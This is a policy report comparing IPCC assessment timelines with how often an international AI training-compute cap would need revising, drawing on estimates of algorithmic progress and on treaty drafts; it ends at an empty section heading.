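# IPCC report timelines and how often an AI compute threshold would need revising

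## How the IPCC makes a report and why compute thresholds go out of date

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is an international body that assesses what researchers know about climate change. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. Volunteer scientists write its reports from the published literature, and the IPCC does no research of its own. Member governments decide which reports to produce and endorse them at the end. A full set of reports takes about five to seven years, a period called an assessment cycle.

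A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in a rule about artificial intelligence (AI). The rule applies to any AI model that took more than that amount to train. Some researchers propose a strict version, the compute cap, above which nobody may train a model at all. These thresholds go out of date quickly because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. A cap that many countries had agreed on would therefore need to be revised repeatedly, presumably by agreement among the same countries. The IPCC is probably the best-known arrangement for getting governments to agree on a technical text, and the time it takes gives a first idea of how long revising a cap might take.

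### The steps of a report

IPCC (2013) sets out the procedure in Appendix A to the Panel's governing principles. The Panel, which is the member governments meeting in plenary session, first adopted the appendix in 1999 and had amended it seven times by 2013. An elected Bureau directs the work between sessions, and each of the three working groups (physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions) has its own Bureau.

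An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate the experts, and the Bureau of the relevant working group selects from the nominees. The Panel, meeting as a plenary session of governments, then decides whether to produce the report and, if so, agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Work on the text can't start until that session.

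Another round of nominations follows, this time for authors. According to the UK government's guidance for its own experts, *Contributing to the IPCC*, a national official called the Focal Point nominates candidates and the IPCC Bureau makes the final selection. Besides expertise, the procedures call for a range of scientific views, a gender balance, a mix of people with and without IPCC experience, and at least one author from a developing country in each group, normally two or more.

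The authors write a first draft from the published literature. They give priority to peer-reviewed work but may also use reports from governments and industry, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* page. Experts from anywhere may then volunteer to review the draft. This review should normally last eight weeks and must last at least six. The authors revise the chapters and add a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers, which governments will later go through line by line. Governments and experts review the second draft and the summary together for at least eight weeks, and each government sends one combined set of comments. After another revision, governments receive the final draft and send written comments on the summary. This last round is also a government review, so the eight-week minimum applies. All these minimums hold "except to the extent decided by the Panel", so governments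 can shorten any of them.

Comments are open for at least 22 weeks across the three rounds, or 24 if the expert review has its normal length. The authors must also answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and two to four Review Editors per chapter check that the authors have dealt with the substance of the comments. The IPCC (2024) counts 206,478 comments on the reports of the sixth assessment cycle (AR6). The second drafts of the three working group reports drew 124,235 of them, about twice as many as the first drafts.

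The drafting schedule also limits how recent the evidence can be. Each report has a literature cut-off, after which no new studies can be added. For AR6, the cut-off for journal acceptance fell roughly one to three months before the authors finished the final draft. Governments then had at least eight weeks to comment, so on this schedule even the newest study had been accepted about three months before governments met to approve the summary.

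That meeting, the approval session, is the last step. Delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence, by consensus, and the authors attend to make sure the chapters support every change.

### Acceptance, adoption and approval

Governments go through only part of the report in this way. The IPCC has three levels of endorsement, which differ in how closely governments examine the text.

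| Level | What governments do | Which texts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree every line | Summaries for Policymakers |
| Adoption | Discuss and agree the text section by section | The longer part of a Synthesis Report (which draws together the reports of one cycle); overview chapters of methodology reports |
| Acceptance | Agree that the text gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without discussing it line by line | The full chapters of working group reports and special reports |

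Governments approve the summary in the working group, where each of them has a seat. The Panel can then accept the summary but cannot change its wording, according to the IPCC's fact sheet on approval. The authors remain responsible for the chapters, but after acceptance they may change them only to make minor editorial corrections or to keep them consistent with the summary. For a Synthesis Report, the procedures set aside five to seven working days for governments to approve a summary of five to ten pages and adopt a longer text of 30 to 50 pages. The slow, line-by-line approval therefore covers only a very small share of what the authors have written.

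The IPCC adopted much of this procedure in response to attacks on it. According to *Procedures* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on the Panel, the IPCC created the post of Review Editor after critics accused lead authors of breaking the rules in the second assessment, in 1996. It added a conflict-of-interest policy and a formal protocol for correcting errors after the controversies of 2009 and 2010, which included a gross mistake about the melting of Himalayan glaciers. The chapter also warns that practice can differ from the rules, because working groups have their own habits and the rules leave room for interpretation.

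### Training computation and why regulators count it

Developers train an AI model by running very large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part.

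FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s (also written FLOPS) measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that speed for a week, the chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. To reach 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running at full rated speed for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks.

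The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and the model's provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report on models above 10^26. Neither rule prohibits a model because of its size alone, as a compute cap would. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training above a set amount of compute, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and verify each other's compliance.

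Regulators care about what a model can do and what harm might follow, but they count computation because they can measure it more easily. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these trends, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and that an outside party such as a data-centre operator can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. They also point out that a developer who cuts computation to stay under the threshold, using the same algorithms, ends up with a weaker model. They put the computing cost of a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, so a high threshold spares small firms.

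The first of these reasons matters most for a cap. A model's abilities can be tested only after it has been trained, so a prohibited model would already exist by the time anyone tested it. Barnett argues that states could hardly verify that all copies of a dangerous model had been deleted, and that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few.

Training compute is still only a loose proxy for risk. More compute is associated with lower training error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but Heim and Koessler concede that none of these links is tight. Improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains come increasingly from such techniques and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Developers can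 also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which costs far less than training from scratch. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), argues that fixing a number in law is "shortsighted" because nobody can say with confidence how much risk a given amount of compute brings, and the answer keeps changing.

Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should serve only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, and that the decision should then rest on better tests. This is a good defence of the EU's rule but a much weaker defence of a cap, where the threshold alone determines what is allowed. They do accept that a threshold may determine more on its own if it is so high that it affects only a few rich companies.

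### How a fixed cap lets in stronger models

Suppose governments sign a treaty that caps training at 10^24 FLOP, to block a kind of model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train. Researchers then find better designs and training methods, which repeatedly halve the computation needed for that model. After three halvings it needs 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still over the cap, and after a fourth it needs about 0.6 × 10^24. Training the model is then legal, even though the cap hasn't changed.

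After the computation needed for a given capability has halved four times, a developer who stays at a limit of 10^24 FLOP can achieve what once took 16 times as much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both as falling computation for a fixed capability and as rising capability for a fixed amount of computation. Either way, a cap has to fall as fast as algorithmic efficiency improves if it is to keep excluding the same models. The rate of improvement is disputed, and the estimates that Barnett cites range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

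A cap might slow this erosion by making research harder, since testing new methods also takes computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates what share of a catalogue of past innovations researchers could have developed under caps of various sizes, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett's regime therefore restricts some AI research as well, which is necessary because lowering the cap works only for so long. As the computation needed for a dangerous model shrinks, the training fits on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, a cap would be close to unenforceable.

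Heim and Koessler advise regulators against setting thresholds in "effective compute" for now. This measure adjusts the raw figure for better algorithms, so using it could build the correction into the rule. But researchers have not settled which measure of performance to base it on, and the figure is not reliably known until after training, which defeats the purpose of a prohibition.

### Why some governments want thresholds raised

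In Europe, the argument has mostly been that a fixed reporting threshold comes to cover too many models. Developers have been using four to five times more computation on training each year, so a threshold that once covered a handful of leading models later covers ordinary ones too. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. They forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. If the threshold instead covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest training run to date, the median forecast would stay at 14 to 16 new models a year.

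France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

Better algorithms create what Heim and Koessler call a regulatory dilemma for reporting thresholds. They make a model of a given size more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but they also bring capable models within reach of start-ups and universities, which is a reason to raise it and spare them the paperwork. Heim and Koessler also treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, since a society that gets better at coping with a given capability can tolerate it. That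 point applies to caps as well, if governments are willing to rely on it. But an outdated cap permits what it was meant to forbid, whereas a reporting threshold that has become too low mainly wastes the time of companies and officials.

The IPCC has never had to keep a number like an AI compute threshold up to date. It assesses knowledge and sets no binding limits, and its principles require its reports to be neutral on policy. Its timetable therefore shows how long governments and scientists take to agree on a statement of the evidence, but doesn't include any time they would then need to agree on a rule.

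## How fast algorithms improve and how often a threshold would need revising

How often governments would need to revise a compute threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, and researchers disagree about that. Estimates of how much the computation needed for a given capability falls each year range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

Researchers report how fast algorithms improve either as the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability falls each year, or as a halving time, the time it takes that computation to fall by half. The halving time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor. A threefold fall each year gives a halving time of about 7.5 months, a tenfold fall about 3.6 months, and a 60-fold fall about two months.

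### The historical baseline

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual starting point. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The estimate uses results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each tested on at least one of three standard collections of text. The tests measure perplexity, or how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text.

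Newer models are usually also bigger, so a plain comparison of old and new scores mixes better algorithms with more computation. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law that predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and the amount of text D in its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. They then assumed that a later model performs as if its parameters and training text were multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with time. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so multiplying these two factors gives the gain in computation. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fitting. In the version they chose, the computation needed for a given performance halves every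 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

The data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so they miss most of what developers have since gained from later stages of training. The equation also treats all developers as having equally good algorithms on any given date, which is clearly false. Anson Ho, one of the paper's two first authors, now emphasises this weakness in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that it could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

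### Faster estimates from recent models

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on benchmarks, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and the amount of text each model processed and produced. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Among the models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

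Competition and cheaper chips explain part of that fall. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so sellers can charge little more than the computing costs. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the science questions.

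This measures the computation needed to run a model, while a training cap limits the computation needed to make one, so it may not confirm the eight-month figure even though the two seem to agree. A developer can spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run, which lowers the price per answer but raises the cost of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, argues for similar reasons that the agreement between several "three times a year" figures is a coincidence. The price trend also varied widely with quality, from a 31-fold fall per year for models in the highest band of scores to a 1.7-fold fall in the lowest.

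MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much faster rate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that favours international limits on AI development. For each of a series of scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, the author fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that score with less training computation than any earlier model. The lines give a weighted average of about 60-fold a year and a median of 16-fold. The author expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

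One critic objected that a few inefficient models drove the result. Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model used so much computation for what they could do that almost any later model looks like a large improvement on them. When the author excluded both models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic accepted that the objection was wrong in that form. The method is still fragile, because the estimated rates for different scores range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and several are based on only two or three models.

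Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used far more data, covering 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression divided differences in score among training computation, release date, developer and everything else. The part tied to release date, which all developers shared, was equivalent to a 7.5-fold saving in computation. The midpoints of their first and last release periods are about 19 months apart, so the computation needed for a given score fell roughly 3.5-fold a year, halving in just under seven months.

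The differences between developers were much larger than that. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used computation about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did on average, while DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The least computation any major developer used to train a model that reached a fairly low score fell 50-fold over the sample period, or close to 8,000-fold if small developers are included.

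Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article is now that algorithms improve tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This covers all of training, including the later stages that the 2024 paper left out. Ho says the estimate is uncertain and might change from one day to the next. The rate is hard to measure because companies often don't publish how much computation they used, and most benchmarks stop being informative within a few years as models reach the maximum score.

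### Slower progress in controlled experiments

All the estimates above come from comparing models that companies and universities had already built. Progress looks much slower when researchers retrain old and new designs under the same conditions.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, removed modern components one at a time, and measured how much more computation each model then needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the change of basic design, reduced it 7.9-fold together. Multiplying the separate reductions would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates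 for changes they hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unaccounted for.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the gap comes from improvements that are worth more in larger training runs. Until about 2017, language models commonly used a design called the LSTM, which the Transformer then replaced. In their experiments the Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach one level of error, and 29 times less to reach a lower, more demanding one. They extended this trend to the scale of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and got the following breakdown:

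- The change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain.
- A better rule for dividing computation between model size and data, adopted in 2022, accounts for 3.7-fold.
- Everything that doesn't depend on scale accounts for 2.6-fold.

Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The 22,000-fold figure is still 6.5 times larger. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, algorithmic progress over about a decade might have been just 20-fold, less than the gain from faster chips.

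If this is right, part of what looks like steady invention is the growth of training runs. In a hypothetical example from the February blog post, developers adopt the Transformer in 2018, invent nothing afterwards and build bigger models each year. The Transformer's lead over the old design keeps growing, and a study like that of Ho and colleagues would record this as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress can depend entirely on which design is used for comparison. One series of modern models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

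The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. According to the Epoch AI article, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and under 10^17 for LSTMs, so the results for large models are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain by scale, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

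Two experiments from 2026 also found slow progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP, on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. The computation needed for a given score on a set of fairly easy benchmarks fell 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han warn that their models were too small to benefit from some improvements, and that careful data selection may matter less for large models. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found progress of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant.

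| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Cheapest training run to reach a fixed score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | Gains shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold | 6.7 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues on prices | Running a model at a fixed score, 2024–2025 | About 3-fold | 7.6 months |
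| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues on origins | Pre-training, extrapolated to the largest runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Patel and Han | Small pre-training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 18 months |

### Which rate matters for a cap

A cap fails as soon as anyone can legally train the kind of model it was meant to prevent, so regulators should care most about the least computation needed to reach that capability. The MIRI estimate comes closest to measuring this. It includes methods that Ho and colleagues left out, such as training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case described in the Epoch AI article, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training computation. The MIRI estimate also counts gains from letting models compute for longer when they answer, which a cap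 on training wouldn't restrict.

How much of this would continue under a cap depends on where governments set it. Developers could still use existing models to train smaller ones, so the smaller models would probably keep catching up quickly. If the cap were meant to prevent models more capable than any that exist, developers would have no such model to train from, and progress would probably be slower.

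Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute. A 61-fold advantage equals nearly six halvings of the compute needed, or about four years of progress at eight months per halving. If regulators set a cap based on what an average developer can do, the most efficient developer might already be able to reach the same capability with less compute than the cap allows. The 61-fold figure comes mostly from small models and a single benchmark, so it may not hold for runs near a cap. But it suggests that regulators should start from the most efficient models they can find.

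Gundlach and colleagues write, however, that because of scale dependence, limits on computation, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". If training runs can't grow, developers miss the extra gains that come with size. They may also overlook good ideas, because an improvement that matters only in large runs shows little benefit in a small test. The earlier estimate in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found little slowing, but it addressed whether researchers would have enough compute for their experiments under a cap, which is a separate question.

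However, applying the slow rates from small experiments directly to a cap of, say, 10^24 FLOP would be a mistake. That cap is nearly 80 times the 2023 scale that Gundlach and colleagues used in their extrapolation and 100,000 times the largest runs of Patel and Han. Developers under such a cap could still use nearly everything they had learned from large models. If better data is the main source of progress, treaty provisions that restrict research on algorithms would also have to cover work on data.

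AI systems that do AI research could speed progress up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which better AI raises the productivity of researchers, who then make better AI. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without more computing power or staff if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think it is rising. As one sign of this, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists a July 2026 finding that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex project completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year.

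Tadepalli uses a different model and finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations, but warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. The rate of efficiency improvement alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all the other inputs together. Selecting data could be especially easy to automate. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that an automated researcher could try different datasets and see which works best. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow the acceleration without stopping it.

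Nobody has observed AI development under a cap, so the relative size of these two effects is a guess. Tadepalli's model doesn't include limits on training computation. If a government planned its revisions on the assumption that a cap slows progress, and that assumption was wrong, it would find out only after the cap had let stronger models through.

### How long a threshold can stay in force

The pace of algorithmic improvement, whatever it is, limits how long a threshold can last. Suppose the newest evidence behind a threshold dates from month zero, when the capability to be controlled takes an amount of computation C. If the computation needed halves every h months, then after t months the same capability takes only C × 2^(−t/h).

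The threshold doesn't take effect at month zero. Experts have to assess the evidence and governments have to agree on a number, and the time this takes is the evidence lag, L. The threshold then stays in force for the revision interval, T, until the next one replaces it. On its last day it therefore rests on evidence that is L + T months old, and over that time efficiency has improved by a factor of

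2^((L + T)/h)

If governments are willing to accept an improvement by a factor of k, the tolerated drift, before they consider the threshold out of date, they need

L + T ≤ h × log2(k)

The table shows the drift for different values of L + T. The halving times of 5, 8 and 14 months are roughly the lower bound, central figure and upper bound from Ho and colleagues. The last row uses the faster MIRI figure.

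| Pace of improvement | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 20 | 64 |
| Halving every 8 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 | 180 | 1,450 |
| Halving every 5 months | 2.3 | 5.3 | 28 | 4,100 | 114,000 |
| 60-fold a year | 7.7 | 60 | 3,600 | 780 million | 2.8 trillion |

Improvement of 60-fold a year can only be temporary. If it continued for seven years, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP to train would take about a hundredth of a second on a single A100 chip, which is absurd. The last row is therefore useful mainly for its first two or three columns, and the largest numbers aren't forecasts. Even at moderate rates, however, five or seven years is long enough to be a problem. With a halving time of eight months, a threshold based on seven-year-old evidence would be off by a factor of more than a thousand.

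The tolerable efficiency gain, k, is a political choice, but the purpose of a cap suggests a value. In the earlier example, governments set a cap of 10^24 FLOP to prevent the training of models that take 10^25. This tenfold margin makes k 10, because once efficiency has improved by more than that, developers can train equally capable models under the cap. The next table gives the longest permissible L + T for that margin and for two stricter ones.

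| Pace of improvement | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 47 months |
| Halving every 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| Halving every 5 months | 5 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| 60-fold a year | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months |

At Ho's tenfold a year, a tenfold margin lasts exactly one year.

The evidence lag, L, uses up part of this time before the threshold applies. With a halving time of eight months and k = 4, a threshold is out of date 16 months after the evidence it is based on, so governments that need a year to turn evidence into a rule have four months before the rule needs replacing. If they need more than 16 months, the threshold is already out of date when it takes effect, and revising it more often doesn't help unless they also turn evidence into rules faster. Starting each review before the last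 one has finished shortens T, the time between revisions, but not L.

A slow procedure can have a short evidence lag if it admits new studies until late in the process. If a body takes two years over each revision, starts the next one immediately, and stops accepting evidence three months before the new threshold takes effect, then L is three months and T is 24. At a halving time of eight months, the drift reaches about 10-fold, and nearly all of it comes from the interval between revisions. A shorter review would help mainly by letting the body revise more often.

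Governments could also delay the first revision by starting with a lower cap. Halving the initial cap makes it last one halving time longer, so if the halving time is eight months, a cap four times lower lasts 16 months longer. But a lower cap also bans weaker and presumably safer models from the first day.

The formula assumes smooth progress at a constant pace. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small refinements alternate with rare, large jumps when a new design arrives. A fixed cap could then see little drift for several years before a single jump used up its whole margin, and no regular revision schedule would catch that in time. If the pace doubled steadily over two years, cutting the halving time from eight months to four, the drift over those two years would be about 23-fold, compared with 8-fold at a constant pace.

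### A cap that falls automatically

Governments could avoid negotiating every reduction by agreeing at the start that the cap will fall on a fixed schedule. Reviewers would then only need to check whether the schedule is falling at the right speed. If the schedule assumes a halving time of a months and the true one is h, the error after t months is

2^(t × (1/h − 1/a))

When the schedule's halving time equals the actual one, the exponent is zero and the cap keeps pace with algorithmic progress indefinitely. If the schedule assumes eight months but the actual halving time is five, the cap is about 3.5 times too high after two years and 79 times too high after seven. A fixed cap would be about 28 times too high after two years and 114,000 times too high after seven.

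A cap that falls on a schedule can therefore be revised less often. With a true halving time of five months and k = 4, a fixed cap allows ten months for L + T, while a cap that halves every eight months allows almost 27. With the falling cap, a one-year lag in the evidence would also cause an error of a factor of 1.9 instead of 5.3.

An automatic schedule can also make the cap too strict, whereas a fixed cap only gets looser as algorithms improve. If the true halving time is 14 months and the schedule assumes eight, the cap is 2.4 times too low after two years, four times too low after a little over three, and about 23 times too low after seven. So if the true halving time is anywhere between 5 and 14 months, an eight-month schedule stays within a factor of four for just over two years. The schedule helps much less if the assumed rate is badly wrong. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year,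 for example, an eight-month schedule is off by a factor of four in less than six months.

A fixed cap gets weaker for as long as governments fail to agree on a new one. If the cap instead fell automatically, it would keep tightening during a deadlock, so the countries that wanted it looser would have the stronger reason to resume negotiations.

Reviewers would still have to measure the rate, and a year of data might not be enough. After one year, efficiency would differ only 1.9-fold between a halving time of five months and one of eight. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread among models from the same developer, so reviewers would need many models, or several years, to tell the two rates apart. They might have better data than researchers have now, because a government enforcing a cap would have to collect figures for training computation anyway. Cunningham and colleagues list the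 uncertainty in those figures since 2024 as a main weakness of current estimates.

Even if a cap is lowered on an accurate schedule, it eventually falls to the level of training runs too small to monitor. A cap of 10^24 FLOP that halves every eight months falls to about 7 × 10^20 FLOP after seven years. One A100 chip running at its full rated speed can do that much computation in under four weeks.

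## How treaty drafts and existing laws provide for revising thresholds

Two published treaty drafts would ban AI training above 10^24 FLOP, and both provide for changing that number. The EU's AI Act and a California law also have revision clauses, though they use thresholds only to decide which developers have extra duties. The four texts differ most in who decides on changes. One of the drafts lets a single official lower the cap immediately, while in California an agency sends the legislature recommendations once a year.

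### A yearly conference of all parties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulate developers of systems above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. The parties would meet in Geneva one year after the treaty took effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. They could also discuss changes to the Danger Threshold at these meetings.

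Miotti's draft treaty has no voting rule and no date on which a new number would become binding. The conference can only review the thresholds and discuss changes. The power to adjust them belongs to an international agency that doesn't exist yet, and the parties promise only to negotiate about creating it. Until it exists, nobody clearly has the authority to change the number. States would probably have to amend the treaty, and under the general law of treaties an amendment binds only those that accept it, so some countries could end up with a lower cap than others. The ozone treaty avoids this problem with a rule that lets the parties tighten existing limits for everyone.

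The draft also sets a standard of evidence only for lifting the cap, not for lowering it. Lifting it requires "compelling evidence" that the agency can build and deploy human-level AI safely.

Each reduction would be expensive for the parties, because the ban covers possession and use as well as development. Lowering the cap from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 would outlaw every existing model whose training compute fell between those figures, including models that companies had built legally and sold to customers. Governments might well postpone a reduction for that reason. A separate clause bans human-level AI however little computation it takes, so the treaty would still prohibit such systems if the cap were outdated. But regulators could enforce that clause only after a developer had trained the model.

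### A technical body with emergency powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), leaves the decision to far fewer people. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. Developers could continue training models that predate the agreement, but with no more than 10^23 FLOP. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. The Council oversees a Coalition Technical Body and appoints its Director-General, whom it can recall, for a four-year term.

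Ordinarily, the technical body proposes a new threshold, and either member of the Council can veto it. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Director-General can use the same emergency power to change the maximum size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research.

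The draft is ambiguous about what happens in the ordinary procedure if a government doesn't respond. In Article III the technical body "proposes" changes, but in Article IV it "may modify" the thresholds. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft supports the second reading, in which the body updates the thresholds and the Council can veto the changes. A new threshold would then stand if neither government objected. If the Council instead has to approve each change, either government can block one by doing nothing. Emergency changes clearly do need the Council's approval, so an emergency reduction supported by only the United States or only China would lapse after a month. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could then reissue it.

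Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as an advantage because it prevents governments from loosening the thresholds under short-term pressure. The rule would stop one government from raising the cap alone, but the draft applies it to reductions as well as increases. A fixed cap becomes weaker as algorithms improve, so the rule also makes an outdated cap difficult to lower. An emergency reduction that stayed in force until both governments voted to end it would fit the agreement's purpose better, although it would give the Director-General a great deal of power and might make both governments less willing to sign.

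The technical body has no deadline for reviewing the thresholds. The only scheduled review is a conference every three years, which covers the whole agreement, and Scher and colleagues note that it may need to meet more often. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls about 23-fold in three years. The technical body would therefore have to make most revisions between conferences, on its own initiative.

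The body would at least have good evidence. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, a government must send the body the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. The body can then test the finished model and use the results to judge whether the thresholds need to change, without waiting for anyone to publish a study. However, these runs may use only techniques on an approved list, so the tests would mostly measure what approved techniques can do. They would miss a new method that someone had developed in secret or tried only in small runs.

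The first threshold could also be out of date before the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because it was slightly below the computation used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave some room for better algorithms. Their example, DeepSeek-V3, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the computation needed halved every eight months, a comparable model would need only about 0.75 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, which the cap would allow. Miotti had proposed the same limit in 2023. With the same halving time, a model trained at that limit in 2025 could do what would have taken about eight times as much computation when he proposed it.

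The two drafts also differ in how easily a country could leave the treaty to avoid a reduction it disliked. Miotti's draft requires six months' notice. Scher and colleagues' draft requires twelve, and during that time the country has to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

### The EU's delegated acts

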